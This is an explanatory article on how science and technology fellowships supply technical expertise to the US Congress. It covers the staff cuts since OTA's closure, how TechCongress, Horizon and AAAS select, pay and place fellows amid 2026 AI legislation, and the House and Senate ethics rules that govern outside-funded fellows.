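# Science and technology fellowships in the United States Congress

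## Why Congress uses technical experts it does not pay

A science and technology fellow in the United States Congress is a scientist, engineer or other specialist who works in a congressional office for a limited period, usually about a year, while an outside organization pays their full salary. Fellows do much the same work as legislative aides, such as reading draft bills, briefing the member and preparing questions for hearings. The best-known programs belong to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, and to two technology nonprofits, TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

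Congress needs such people partly because of the American system of government. In a parliamentary system, civil servants in the executive develop much of the policy. Congress has to write the laws itself, and its members and their aides are seldom close to current science, as Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out in Transformer's 2026 article *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Congress therefore has to get technical knowledge from its own staff or from outsiders.

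### Personal offices and committees

Members of Congress have small personal offices. House offices averaged 15 staff in 2023, about eight of them in Washington and the rest in the member's home district (Petersen, *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, 2023). Since 1975 the House has capped each office at 18 permanent employees, plus up to four more in part-time and similar posts. The Washington staff also handle scheduling and the press, which leaves only a few aides for legislation. Senators have more staff, with 2,507 people in their Washington offices in 2022, or about 25 per senator (Petersen and Wolanin, *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*, 2023).

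Legislative aides in a personal office each cover several subjects, and AI is usually just one of them. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, told Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, that an office normally has a designated person for AI questions, "but it’s one of multiple things that that staffer has to handle". The pay does little to attract specialists. The Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024* lists $78,605 for a House legislative assistant and $120,715 for a legislative director, the aide who runs an office's policy work. AI companies offer salaries and stock that Congress could not match.

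Most of Congress's specialists work for committees, which hold hearings on bills and amend them before the full chamber votes. Each committee has a staff that works only on its subjects. According to Irwin, technical knowledge mostly passes from committee staff, who prepare briefings for the committee's members, to personal aides, who interpret the briefings and fit them to their own member's priorities. Members without a seat on the relevant committee have less access to this knowledge. The Senate loosened this arrangement somewhat in 1975, when it gave each senator money for personal aides to help with committee work. According to the U.S. Senate's history of committee staff, those aides answered to the senator, not the committee's chair.

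The majority party hires most committee staff, so expertise can leave when control of a chamber changes. Irwin noted in October 2026 that if Republicans lost the House, Democrats would choose most of the few AI experts in Congress. In mid-November, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) referred to the weeks left before Democrats took power.

### The loss of in-house expertise

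Congress created its own technical agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. OTA usually worked at the request of committee leaders, under a politically balanced board of legislators. Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) counts about 750 OTA publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Many readers found the work balanced and authoritative, while critics called it slow and costly and said that other bodies could do the same job. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, during Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government. The agency closed on 29 September 1995 with a full-time staff of 143, according to its closing notice (Office of Technology Assessment, 1996). House committees lost far more people that year, when their staff fell from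 1,947 to 1,258, and they had 1,170 staff in 2023. The support agencies, which serve both chambers, also shrank. Brookings' *Staffs of Congressional Support Agencies, FY1946* (2017) gives long-run staff figures for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and evaluates federal programs, and for the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' research questions. Brown (2026), GAO's acting head, gives its current size in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*.

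| Staff | 1992 | 1996 | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House committees | 2,233 | 1,306 | 1,170 (2023) | Petersen |
| Senate committees | 1,216 | 929 | 1,194 (2022) | Petersen and Wolanin |
| GAO | 5,062 | 3,677 | 3,353 (fiscal 2026) | Brookings; Brown |
| Congressional Research Service | 838 | 729 | 609 (2015) | Brookings |
| OTA | 143 | closed | closed | Brookings |

The committee counts in the table come from telephone directories and are approximate. House committee staff peaked in 1992, so measuring from that year gives the largest decline. The latest GAO figure is in full-time equivalents, while the older ones count full-time employees. Senate committees lost staff in the 1990s but have since regained nearly all of it, so the lasting decline in committee staff is mainly in the House. GAO's main work is auditing, so the drop in its staff does not imply a matching loss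 of technologists.

In 2019, at the direction of Congress, GAO set up a science and technology assessment team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100; the original plan was for 140. The team's work includes an assessment of generative AI. Kosar told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but does not fully replace OTA. GAO's budget is also in dispute. The House Appropriations Committee advanced a bill in May 2026 that would cut it by 25%, while the draft that Senate Republicans released in November would raise it by nearly 6%, to $860 million. Even that amount, which matches Brown's request, would support only 3,210 full-time equivalents, because costs have risen while the budget has stayed flat since fiscal 2024. Stopgap funding runs out on 11 December.

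Congress could reverse much of this. It never repealed the statute that set up OTA, and in 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive the office, though the final spending law left the money out. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, estimates that an equivalent today would cost close to $100 million a year, a tiny share of the federal budget. In Kosar's view, Congress has not acted because voters tend to assume it already has too many staff, and few politicians care to argue otherwise. He welcomes privately funded fellowships on the whole, but he also asks why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise it could hire.

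### The demand in 2026

AI has made the shortage more visible. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by mid-September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, while lawmakers introduced another wave of proposals. Few of these bills may become law, but staff still have to read them, amend them and advise on them.

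The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, runs to nearly 270 pages and would set rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Narrower bills also raise technical questions. The GUARD Act would require age verification for chatbot users, and the Kill Switch Act would require leading developers to keep the ability to shut down or throttle their models. An aide who wants to know whether these requirements are workable, or how a company might comply only on paper, needs someone who understands how these systems run.

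Very few offices have that person on the payroll. Irwin reported on 20 October 2026 that there "appear to be" no aides whom House members employ directly to work only on AI, though Moran was about to recruit one. The finding does not cover committee staff, the Senate or fellows paid by outside organizations. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Transformer that congressional aides increasingly come to him with little more than "my boss wants to do something on AI". His organization trains congressional staff in AI policy, so it has some stake in the shortage, but his account fits Irwin's finding.

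Companies are ready to supply the expertise that Congress lacks. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million and Google $16.5 million on lobbying about AI and other subjects, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. Companies brief the same overstretched aides, and Hammond's example of the difficulty is Nvidia, which has many people who understand chips but also a large commercial interest in the rules on selling them. A fellow is meant to be an alternative, someone with technical knowledge who works for the member in the member's office. Critics say the fellowships themselves too often have links to the technology industry.

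### Who sits at the next desk

A congressional committee might have a staff lawyer, a fellow, an engineer on loan from a federal agency and a student intern all working on an AI bill. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) defines these roles largely by who pays the person. The Senate has its own rules, but the same kinds of people work there.

| Person | Who pays | Who directs the daily work | Main limit in the House |
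|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The House | The member or committee that hired them | 18 permanent employees in a personal office |
| Fellow | The outside organization that runs the program, or the fellow's usual employer | The office where the fellow works | Temporary, and part of an established program |
| Intern | Nobody, a school or other outside body, or the House | The office where the intern works | 120 days in any twelve months if the House pays |
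| Volunteer | Nobody | The office, within a defined program | May not take over the duties of paid staff |
| Detailee | Usually the executive agency that lends them | The committee that borrows them | Committees only, for up to a year |

Interns and fellows are the easiest to confuse because both are officially there to learn. An intern is usually a student whose time in the office is part of an education, while a fellow is in mid-career. The House definition assumes that a fellow's employer keeps paying the usual salary, which suits a university professor or a company scientist on leave. It fits less well when someone has left a job to join TechCongress or Horizon and lives on what the program pays. The House Ethics Committee still accepts that kind of arrangement, and one of its worked examples is a visiting fellow who receives a stipend and health insurance from the program.

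Detailees, who are agency employees on loan to Congress, also bring technical knowledge, and the government already pays them. A committee that wants a nuclear engineer can ask the Department of Energy to lend one, and the engineer remains the department's employee for most purposes. Federal law provides for such loans to committees but not to personal offices, so a House member who wants a specialist on their personal staff must hire one or find a fellow. Detailees also come from the executive branch, which Congress is supposed to oversee.

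Some people called fellows are regular government employees. The Foundation for American Innovation, for example, runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for people who already work in Congress or the administration, and their offices keep paying them while they take the course. The title "fellow" is therefore a poor guide to who pays someone. Business cards help only a little, because people whom the House does not pay are not allowed to carry cards that suggest it employs them.

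### From funder to host office

Most fellowships involve a funder, a sponsor and a host office. The funder, which may be a foundation, a company or a wealthy individual, gives money to the sponsor, the organization that runs the program, chooses the fellows and pays them. The fellows work in a host office, either a member's personal office or a committee, whose staff assign and supervise their work. For example, Horizon is a sponsor whose first funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, largely finance. A Senate committee that takes in a Horizon fellow is the host office.

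Sometimes one organization is both funder and sponsor. The House Ethics Committee gives the example of a scientist whose employer, a pharmaceutical company, runs a fellowship program and continues to pay her salary while she spends a year with the House Science Committee. The Science Committee may accept her services as long as she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

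An outside sponsor pays the fellow to work under the direction of a congressional office. This arrangement is unusual because both chambers otherwise forbid members to use private money or services for official work. Fellowships fall under an exception for educational programs. The House Ethics Committee expects the sponsor to be independent of any congressional office and willing to confirm in writing that it sponsors the fellow. Members may select or approve the fellows who work in their offices.

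## How the fellowship programs choose, pay and place people

The sponsor decides who becomes a fellow, congressional offices decide whom to invite, and the fellow picks among the invitations. A funder can influence the outcome most before selection begins, when the sponsor works out which subjects to recruit for, how many fellows it can afford and what to pay them.

### Application and screening

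TechCongress recruits early-career applicants, who need two to six years of experience after their first degree, and mid-career applicants, who need at least eight. Graduate study counts towards both. According to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, applicants must be US citizens or eligible for DACA, the program for immigrants who came to the country as children without legal status. They don't need government experience or a computing degree, but they must understand technical subjects well enough to explain them to non-experts. They submit an essay on their qualifications, another on their motives, a technology policy memo and a résumé without their name on it.

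TechCongress's first reviewers score applications without knowing who wrote them. *The Selections Process for our 2023 Fellowships* describes how the program handled the more than 200 applications it received for that year. Staff and a few outside readers scored all of them, and an independent board then ranked the strongest, still without seeing names. Staff checked the ranking to make sure the group that advanced was broadly representative. Typically, 35 to 40 people had a 20-minute interview, and 15 to 20 had a longer one. Interviewers asked everyone the same questions and had to submit their ratings before discussing a candidate. Staff made the final choice. TechCongress's *Selection Timeline* for the 2027 fellowship follows much the same order and sets a target of mid-November 2026 for finalizing the cohort.

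In 2023, TechCongress's selection criteria included an applicant's potential for placement in a congressional office and likelihood of staying in Congress afterwards. TechCongress therefore considered offices' preferences before any office had met a candidate. Its current list of criteria includes neither item, although TechCongress does not present the list as complete.

TechCongress also has each fellow sign a statement that they have no disqualifying conflict of interest. The statement covers past and future work, board seats, consulting, and the financial interests of a partner or dependents. It does not exclude people from the technology industry. The biographies in TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* show that at least five of that year's fellows had worked for Google, Intel, LinkedIn, Meta or Microsoft's GitHub. One had led teen content safety for the Facebook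 app and now handles online safety and other subjects for a senator.

Sponsors look for different interests in applicants. Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress, said it is a "red flag" when someone wants to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency (Bordelon, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, 2023). Horizon recruits for expertise in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. The application for 2027 fellows includes written answers, interviews, references and a short work test that Horizon pays applicants to take (Horizon's call, in Binghamton University, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, 2026).

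Horizon's applicants choose between Congress, the executive branch and think tanks when they apply. Junior fellows, who usually have less than three years' experience and no doctorate, can go only to think tanks. Fellows in Congress are therefore either at Horizon's ordinary level, which typically requires a PhD or at least three years of relevant work, or at a new senior level for people with about 12 or more years' experience. Applicants do not need prior policy experience. Another Horizon notice, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, lists green card holders as eligible, but TechCongress does not accept them unless they qualify through DACA.

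A funder's priorities can affect selection even if the funder never sees an application. The organizers of Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship, which also placed people in Congress, told prospective applicants that they were "particularly excited to support fellows who share OP’s focus" on long-term implications. They expected the program to closely resemble TechCongress and AAAS in training and placement, but named this preference as a difference in selection.

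### Finding an office

TechCongress fellows arrive in Washington in January, before they have been placed in an office. They spend their first three weeks on orientation, learning how bills move, how committees divide up their subjects and how to write a memo for a member. The program normally includes visits to universities, civil society groups and technology companies. In 2026 the fellows also planned a mock-up of the many interest groups involved in policy, visited the Congressional Research Service and heard from former fellows. On 29 January TechCongress held an event on Capitol Hill, also attended by Horizon fellows, where its new fellows met staff from offices that might host them.

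Fellows then look for an office much as they would look for a job, except that the office doesn't have to pay their salary. TechCongress emails their names and biographies to offices and committees in both chambers. Interested offices get in touch, and fellows approach offices they like, often through TechCongress's contacts. According to TechCongress's *How to host a fellow*, an office can interview as many fellows as it likes and make an offer without approval from TechCongress or any House or Senate authority. It can host only one fellow, so it makes one offer at a time and tries someone else if the first fellow declines. TechCongress allows two or three weeks for this process, but in 2026 the interviews ran through February and March.

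The host office provides only a desk and a supervisor's time, and ethics rules forbid it to add to the fellow's stipend. TechCongress generally does not let an office host fellows in two consecutive cycles, because fellows are not supposed to replace permanent employees. Some committees that handle classified material may hesitate to take a fellow, since the program does not require a security clearance.

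TechCongress describes placement as "primarily fellow-driven", but it also commits to serving Democratic and Republican offices equally. It presumably steers the balance through the fellows it selects and the introductions it makes, since an even split would otherwise depend partly on luck. The 2026 placements were nearly even. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists eight fellows with Democratic members or committee staff, six with Republicans, and one with the House Appropriations Committee, with no party given. Five of the 15 joined Senate personal offices, five joined House personal offices and five joined House committees. The subjects of nine fellows include AI.

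The cohort was smaller than TechCongress had planned. In June 2025 TechCongress was aiming for 20 fellows, but 16 arrived in January 2026 and 15 had offices by April. The remaining fellow appears among the 16 biographies but not on the list of placements. TechCongress gives no reason, so he may have withdrawn or taken longer to find a host. TechCongress tells applicants that no fellow has ever failed to find a placement, but it bases this on a total of 95 fellows, a figure several years out of date, so it does not settle what happened in 2026.

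Horizon follows a different order, starting with remote, part-time training from January to March that lets fellows keep their existing jobs and ends with a weekend in Washington. Fellows look for a host in April and May and usually start in the summer, when Horizon begins paying them full-time. They choose which hosts to pursue, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most receive several offers, and Horizon puts its matching rate at nearly 100%. This order is safer for fellows who already have jobs, because they can find a host before they quit.

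A funder has little direct power at this point, since it cannot make an office extend an offer or a fellow accept one. The sponsor's introductions still matter, especially to newcomers who know nobody in Congress, and a funder could in principle ask the sponsor for help in reaching a particular committee. TechCongress' *About Us* states that the organization's funders have no influence over which fellows it selects, how it trains them or where they work, though this is the organization's own assurance.

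### The working year

Once placed, a fellow reports to a senior aide, such as a legislative director or a committee's staff director. The duties listed in TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* include a legislative aide's usual work, helping with committee investigations, and building coalitions with other groups. The office and the fellow agree on the subjects the fellow will cover. TechCongress encourages offices to assign technology policy but does not require it, and supervisors do not have to report back to TechCongress. Horizon likewise leaves supervision entirely to the host.

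The work varies with the office. Lars Schönander, a 2024 fellow with the Senate Small Business Committee, recalled spending much of his time researching and rewriting bills. He also analyzed data on a federal program that funds research by small companies, because Congress had few people who could do this. Crystal Grant, a geneticist, joined Senator Elizabeth Warren's oversight staff in 2020, when Democrats were in the minority and their bills had little chance of passing. She worked on three bills that nobody introduced, and did more through letters and investigations, including work on racial bias in medical algorithms. Both accounts come from TechCongress's site, which naturally favors fellows who enjoyed the experience.

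A fellow's time in an office is shorter than the official term. Early-career TechCongress fellows serve from January to October, but orientation and placement take about the first six weeks. That leaves eight and a half months, or seven for a fellow who does not settle on an office until the end of March. Mid-career fellows stay until December.

TechCongress starts preparing fellows for their next job halfway through the year. It offers career coaching and can extend the stipend by two weeks for early-career fellows and a month for the others. A Horizon fellowship in Congress lasts 12 months, with a possible second term. When the sponsor's funding ends, an office that wants to keep its fellow needs a vacant position and money for the salary.

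### AAAS and the scientific societies

AAAS has the oldest and largest of the three programs. Bordelon reported that by 2023 it had been funding fellows in Congress and federal agencies for 50 years, and that it placed more than 270 scientists and engineers that year. That figure includes everyone working in the agencies, so it is often a poor guide to the program's presence in Congress. The great majority of the program's money comes from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits, but this breakdown doesn't cover the fellows in Congress separately. The six AI fellows whom AAAS added in late 2023 were an exception, because technology companies paid part of the cost.

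Other scientific societies choose and pay their own congressional fellows, and AAAS helps prepare them. One is IEEE-USA, which represents the American members of a worldwide engineering association. Its fellows generally attend the AAAS orientation, which covers the legislative process and the federal budget, and AAAS tells them about openings it knows of. According to IEEE-USA's *General Information*, they then visit offices that interest them, interview and choose among the offers. Fellows in IEEE-USA's separate program on electricity grid policy may receive different training. A society that selects and pays its own fellow has far more control over who comes to Congress than a foundation that gives money to TechCongress, although a congressional office still has to offer the fellow a place.

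A U.S. Senate (2026) list of fellowships and student internships, updated in January, has 98 entries and classes 20 of them as science and technology. One of the 20 is a student internship and another is a duplicate, since the American Geophysical Union appears under two names. Of the remaining 18 fellowships, TechCongress runs two, AAAS and Horizon run one each, and professional societies run 14, alone or together. These societies include the American Chemical Society, the Institute of Navigation and the American Veterinary Medical Association.

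Several scientific programs fall under other headings. The Senate lists the Geological Society of America's fellowship and the Knauss Fellowship of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a federal agency, under environment and energy. The list also includes health fellowships, programs for veterans and the armed services' own legislative fellowships, so a technologist paid from outside is not unusual in a Senate office. The list does not give the number of fellows in each program, and some societies may send only one or two.

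### TechCongress and its money

Moore had the idea for TechCongress while he was legislative director for Representative Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. He had to work out Waxman's position on the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act and found that nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions. He told Bordelon that he ended up asking a large technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". He founded TechCongress in late 2015, and its first fellows started in 2016.

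TechCongress's first funder was Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks nonprofits, also lists a Ford Foundation initiative as a seed funder in its profile *TechCongress Foundation*. TechCongress operated within New America, a think tank, until 2021, according to New America's page *Travis Moore*, and then became an independent nonprofit. By late 2023, Moore said, it was refusing corporate money and relying on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations.

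The published grants fit that description:

- The Knight Foundation gave $1 million in 2018 and $2.25 million in 2022, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Building 21st Century Government with Technology Talent* (2021), a directory entry that its editors have since updated.
- The Hewlett Foundation gave $250,000 over two years in 2019, as Hewlett Foundation's *New America* shows.
- The Packard Foundation gave $450,000 in 2023 and the same amount in 2026, both for general support, as Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* shows.

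TechCongress still says that it takes no money from technology companies or other corporations and that no single funder provides more than a quarter of its budget. The 2026 Packard grant is consistent with this, though a handful of grants cannot prove that no company has given anything. The policy applies to companies, and its wording would not obviously prevent a gift from a wealthy individual like Hoffman. The founders of Hewlett-Packard endowed both the Hewlett and Packard foundations. But a foundation has no products to protect from regulation, and a general support grant, unlike one for a particular kind of fellow, lets TechCongress decide how to spend the money.

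TechCongress placed 123 fellows in its first ten years, through the 2025 cohort. The 15 fellows from 2026 bring the total to 138, consistent with the "nearly 140" in Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*.

TechCongress has also widened its recruitment. For 2026 it added subject tracks in climate technology, digital public services, criminal justice and space, alongside the usual software engineers and security specialists. By its own account, the cohort included only one climate fellow and one in government innovation. For 2027 it replaced the four tracks with three, covering climate and energy, government innovation, and the way the government funds and conducts science, and hoped to recruit one or two people through them. Khan, who manages recruitment, attributes the change to Congress's needs and says that offices were eager for people with mixed backgrounds. Tracks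 like these are still an obvious way for a funder with a favorite subject to influence recruitment.

Moore told Bordelon in 2023 that TechCongress avoided fellowships centered on specific technologies, but the following year it announced the AI Safety Fellowship, which it now calls the AI Security Fellowship. The one-time program was meant to place experienced specialists in federal agencies, not in Congress, to help carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship* lists the Departments of Commerce, Energy, State and Homeland Security as possible hosts. The stipend was $190,000 a year, about twice what a mid-career fellow in Congress received in 2026.

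### Horizon's several programs

Horizon is newer, and its numbers are harder to compare because it runs several programs and sends fellows to several kinds of host. It had placed more than 80 fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks since 2022, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's early 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Horizon names the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party among past hosts, but it does not count Congress separately in the advertisement or in its call for 2027.

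A larger figure, of more than 150, covers the early- and mid-career professionals whom all of Horizon's programs had helped to move into technology policy. It comes from Horizon's review of 2025, as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Longterm Wiki, a site that relies on AI for fact-checking, misreads the quote, labeling the number "Fellows Placed" and marking it as confirmed. One of the other programs is the Career Accelerator, for people who want help with a move into AI policy or a part-time project alongside their research. La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) directs anyone seeking a full-time placement of a year or two to the Horizon Fellowship instead.

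Horizon also runs the 2026 AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which had a July deadline. It is for people who already have government or policy experience and can start quickly. It places them in the executive branch rather than Congress, and is different from the similarly named "rapid response cohort" that AAAS sent to Senate offices in 2023.

### Terms and pay compared

TechCongress paid its 2026 mid-career fellows $96,720 a year. Early-career fellows received $6,125 a month, according to TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*. TechCongress lists this as $73,500 a year, but a ten-month fellowship pays $61,250. It raised the monthly amount to $6,500 for 2027. Fellows can also claim up to $425 a month for health insurance, $2,000 each for relocation, a first month's housing and travel, and $500 for work clothes.

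Horizon pays considerably more. Its ordinary fellows in the 2026 cohort received $113,000 a year, according to the listing *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. The 2027 rate is $130,000, and new senior fellows will earn at least $190,000. Horizon adds $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for relocation.

| | AAAS | TechCongress | Horizon (Congress track) |
|---|---|---|---|
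| Career stage | Professional scientists and engineers | Early career (2 to 6 years) or mid-career (8 or more) | Usually 3 or more years' work or a PhD; senior level usually 12 or more years |
| Term | About a year, from September | 10 months early-career, 12 months mid-career | 12 months, with a possible second term |
| Annual pay | Set by AAAS or the partner society | $73,500 or $96,720 (2026) | $113,000 (2026); $130,000 or at least $190,000 (2027) |
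| Number in Congress | Part of a 2023 total of more than 270, which includes agencies | 15 in 2026 | Part of a total of more than 80 since 2022, which includes agencies and think tanks |
| Who picks the office | The fellow, from the offices that make offers | The fellow, from the offices that make offers | The fellow, from the offices that make offers |

These differences affect who can afford to take a fellowship. TechCongress's early-career rate is slightly below what a House legislative assistant earned in 2024. An ordinary Horizon fellow in 2027 will earn more than a House legislative director, who may well be the fellow's supervisor, earned in 2024. Horizon's salary could determine whether an experienced engineer with a mortgage accepts a fellowship, but a sponsor can pay that much only if its funders are generous.

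## What House and Senate ethics rules allow and forbid

Neither chamber lets private donors pay for its members' official work. The House adopted its ban, now Rule 24, on 2 March 1977 on the recommendation of the Commission on Administrative Review. According to the House Ethics Committee's guidance on fellows, the commission concluded that it was improper for a corporation, a businessman or anyone else to pay for the House's official business, and that a "wall" should separate official from unofficial funds. The House raised members' office allowances at the same time so that public money would cover the real costs.

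Rule 24 prohibits "unofficial office accounts". On 9 May 1977, the House Select Committee on Ethics extended the ban to donated goods and services in its Advisory Opinion No. 6, because it saw "no logical distinction" between giving an office money and giving it labor. If a foundation pays an engineer's salary while she drafts a member's bill, the office receives a gift, just as if the foundation had sent it a check for the same amount.

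The same opinion made the exceptions that allow fellowships in the House. One covers help from federal, state and local agencies, which is why committees can borrow detailees. Another covers internships, fellowships and similar educational programs, as long as the program primarily benefits the participant rather than the member or the office and does not give undue advantage to special interest groups.

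The participant must be the main beneficiary of a fellowship, but an office takes a fellow largely to get technical knowledge that the office lacks. The ethics guidance includes no test, such as a minimum amount of training, for whether education is still the main purpose.

The House Ethics Committee's examples for volunteers, who must not take over the duties of paid staff, suggest how it might view a fellowship. Under those examples, an office could not accept a recent graduate who fills in for busy aides while looking for a job on Capitol Hill, or a retiree who answers telephones to free paid staff for more substantive work. It could accept retirees who serve for six months, receive regular briefings on legislation affecting older people and act as liaisons to others their age. A fellow with three weeks of orientation and a fixed end date looks more like the retirees who receive briefings.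 But if the fellow spends the year as an office's only AI specialist, the office may well benefit more than the fellow, however much the fellow learns.

### The House's limits on fellows

Many of the House's detailed rules on fellows appear in a letter of 29 June 1990. Julian Dixon, who chaired the ethics committee, and John Myers, its senior minority member, sent it to all House members after offices asked whether they could take on people who received no House salary. The committee has since updated the letter, and its current manual keeps most of the contents.

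Both documents contain the House definition of a fellow, which awkwardly assumes that an employer keeps paying the person's usual salary. They also require "an established mid-career education program", a description that hardly fits a TechCongress fellowship for someone two years out of college.

The poor fit probably matters little in practice. Advisory Opinion No. 6 covers "similar educational programs" as well as formal fellowships, and the House's looser definition of an intern requires only that the person be there temporarily and in pursuit of educational objectives. The committee also accepts interns paid by an outside sponsor. People sometimes use the two titles interchangeably, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Internships in Congressional Offices*. The same limits on duties apply to interns and fellows, so an office gains nothing by choosing one label over the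 other.

Under the Committee on House Administration's *Committees' Congressional Handbook*, fellows are part of a committee's staff, but they do not count towards the staff ceiling set by the Speaker because they are not House employees. A committee that has filled all its positions can therefore still add an AI specialist through a fellowship. Detailees do not count towards the ceiling either, but they may number no more than 10% of the committee's permanent ceiling.

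Members and their staff may not raise or disburse money for programs that place fellows in their own offices. A representative may interview TechCongress fellows and make one an offer, but she may not ask a donor to fund a fellow in her office. Without this limit, members could get around Rule 24 by soliciting salaries for their aides through a friendly nonprofit. Advisory Opinion No. 6, as the House Ethics Committee summarizes it, also covered indirect fundraising and programs that place people in House offices generally. The manual's phrase "their own offices" is narrower, so it is unclear whether a member could help raise money for a program that sends fellows only to colleagues.

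The main limit on a fellow's work is that an office should not assign duties that would benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly. The 1990 letter mentions only the sponsoring organization, but in the manual the House Ethics Committee adds anyone else with whom the fellow is affiliated, including an employer. A software engineer on leave from a cloud computing company should therefore not work on a bill that would help the company, even if an independent nonprofit pays her stipend.

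The ethics committee's example is more lenient than its rule. In the example, the drug company scientist on the Science Committee has to avoid only legislation that will "directly benefit" her employer. If the Science Committee took up a bill to expand public funding for basic research in biology, her company might profit from the discoveries years later. The rule would keep her off the bill because it also covers indirect benefits, but the example would seem to let her work on it. A careful office would follow the rule, since the example only illustrates it.

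House guidance is weaker on funders. A foundation that funds Horizon is not the sponsor, and a fellow who has never dealt with the foundation is not obviously affiliated with it. The condition that a program must not give special interests an undue advantage is broad enough to cover funders, but it does not help a legislative director decide which bills a particular fellow should avoid.

It is also unclear whether a policy victory counts as a benefit. The committee seems to have been worried about more than money, since it has warned that people who offer their services to a member may have their own "agenda" and gave this as a reason for caution even with established fellowship programs.

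Foreign nationals may serve as fellows, but their duties should not allow them to influence American policy in a way that benefits their home country. This additional restriction could affect the green card holders whom Horizon accepts. Bills on AI chips often concern trade with particular countries, so a fellow from one of those countries might have to avoid the subject. The House committee also asks offices to seek its advice if a fellow's home country would pay or otherwise support them.

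### Enforcement in the House

In its manual, the House Ethics Committee requires a "paid intern or fellow" to comply with all the standards that apply to House employees, including the gift rule, the ban on soliciting gifts and the limits on payment for speeches and articles. The committee adds that criminal law forbids such people to represent anyone before a federal agency. This passage is hard to reconcile with another, in which the committee concedes that it technically cannot enforce House rules against people who are not House employees.

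The two passages agree if "paid" means paid by the House. In its chapter on gifts, the House Ethics Committee treats fellows as employees only if the House pays them, as it does those in its Wounded Warrior Program for veterans. On that reading, a TechCongress fellow falls outside the rules. However, the requirement to comply appears in a discussion of outside sponsors, so the committee may have meant their fellows too.

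The House Ethics Committee recommends that offices require fellows to follow House rules and get each fellow's agreement to behave in a way that reflects well on the House. An office can presumably dismiss a fellow who breaks that agreement. The committee's power is over the member, who may have to answer for what a fellow does or promises in the member's name.

The enforcement cases in the manual all concern members who relied on outsiders for official work, and most involve Newt Gingrich, the Georgia Republican who became Speaker in 1995. In the 104th Congress (1995–96), the committee found that he had misused volunteer services while assembling his leadership staff. It also found that a volunteer's routine presence in his congressional office gave the appearance of mixing political and official resources, which violated the ban on unofficial accounts. In a second case, the committee objected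 because a volunteer was serving as an "informal advisor" and not as part of a clearly defined educational program, even though Gingrich's office had taken steps to keep the volunteer's activities proper. It directed Gingrich to take immediate steps to prevent similar incidents.

Two more matters came up in the 105th Congress (1997–98), and neither produced a charge over outside help. In one, the ethics committee found substantial documentary evidence that a consultant paid by a political action committee had helped develop and carry out Gingrich's legislative agenda at his request. It dismissed that part of the complaint because the alleged violation was about five years old and nothing suggested it was continuing.

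In the other matter, an employee of an outside organization regularly advised Gingrich on urban issues and often attended official meetings. An investigative subcommittee said this could create the appearance of improperly mixing official and unofficial resources. It brought no charge because the activity had ended before Gingrich received two earlier letters of reproval about outside help. Of all the people in these cases, this adviser most resembles a fellow, because an outside organization paid the adviser's salary while the adviser took part in Gingrich's official work. But the adviser was not in an educational program with a sponsor and a fixed term.

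The 106th Congress case (1999–2000) was more serious. A member admitted accepting scheduling and advisory services from his former chief of staff for 18 months after she resigned. She screened his appointments, arranged meetings (some for her own clients), and directed House employees to attend particular events. The committee called this a significant violation because it was repeated and prolonged, and because she was doing work that congressional employees normally do.

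None of these people was a fellow in an established program, and the manual includes no case about a fellow who worked on something that helped a sponsor or funder. The cases, the latest of which is about 25 years old, show why an office should want a recognized program and written confirmation from its sponsor, but they are little help in deciding which bills not to assign to a fellow.

### The Senate's code of conduct

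Senate Rule 38 has the same purpose as House Rule 24. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Code of Official Conduct Training* (2026) summarizes it as "Senate work = Senate pays". A senator may cover official expenses with public money, personal money or, for some purposes, surplus campaign funds, but may not use campaign funds to pay staff salaries.

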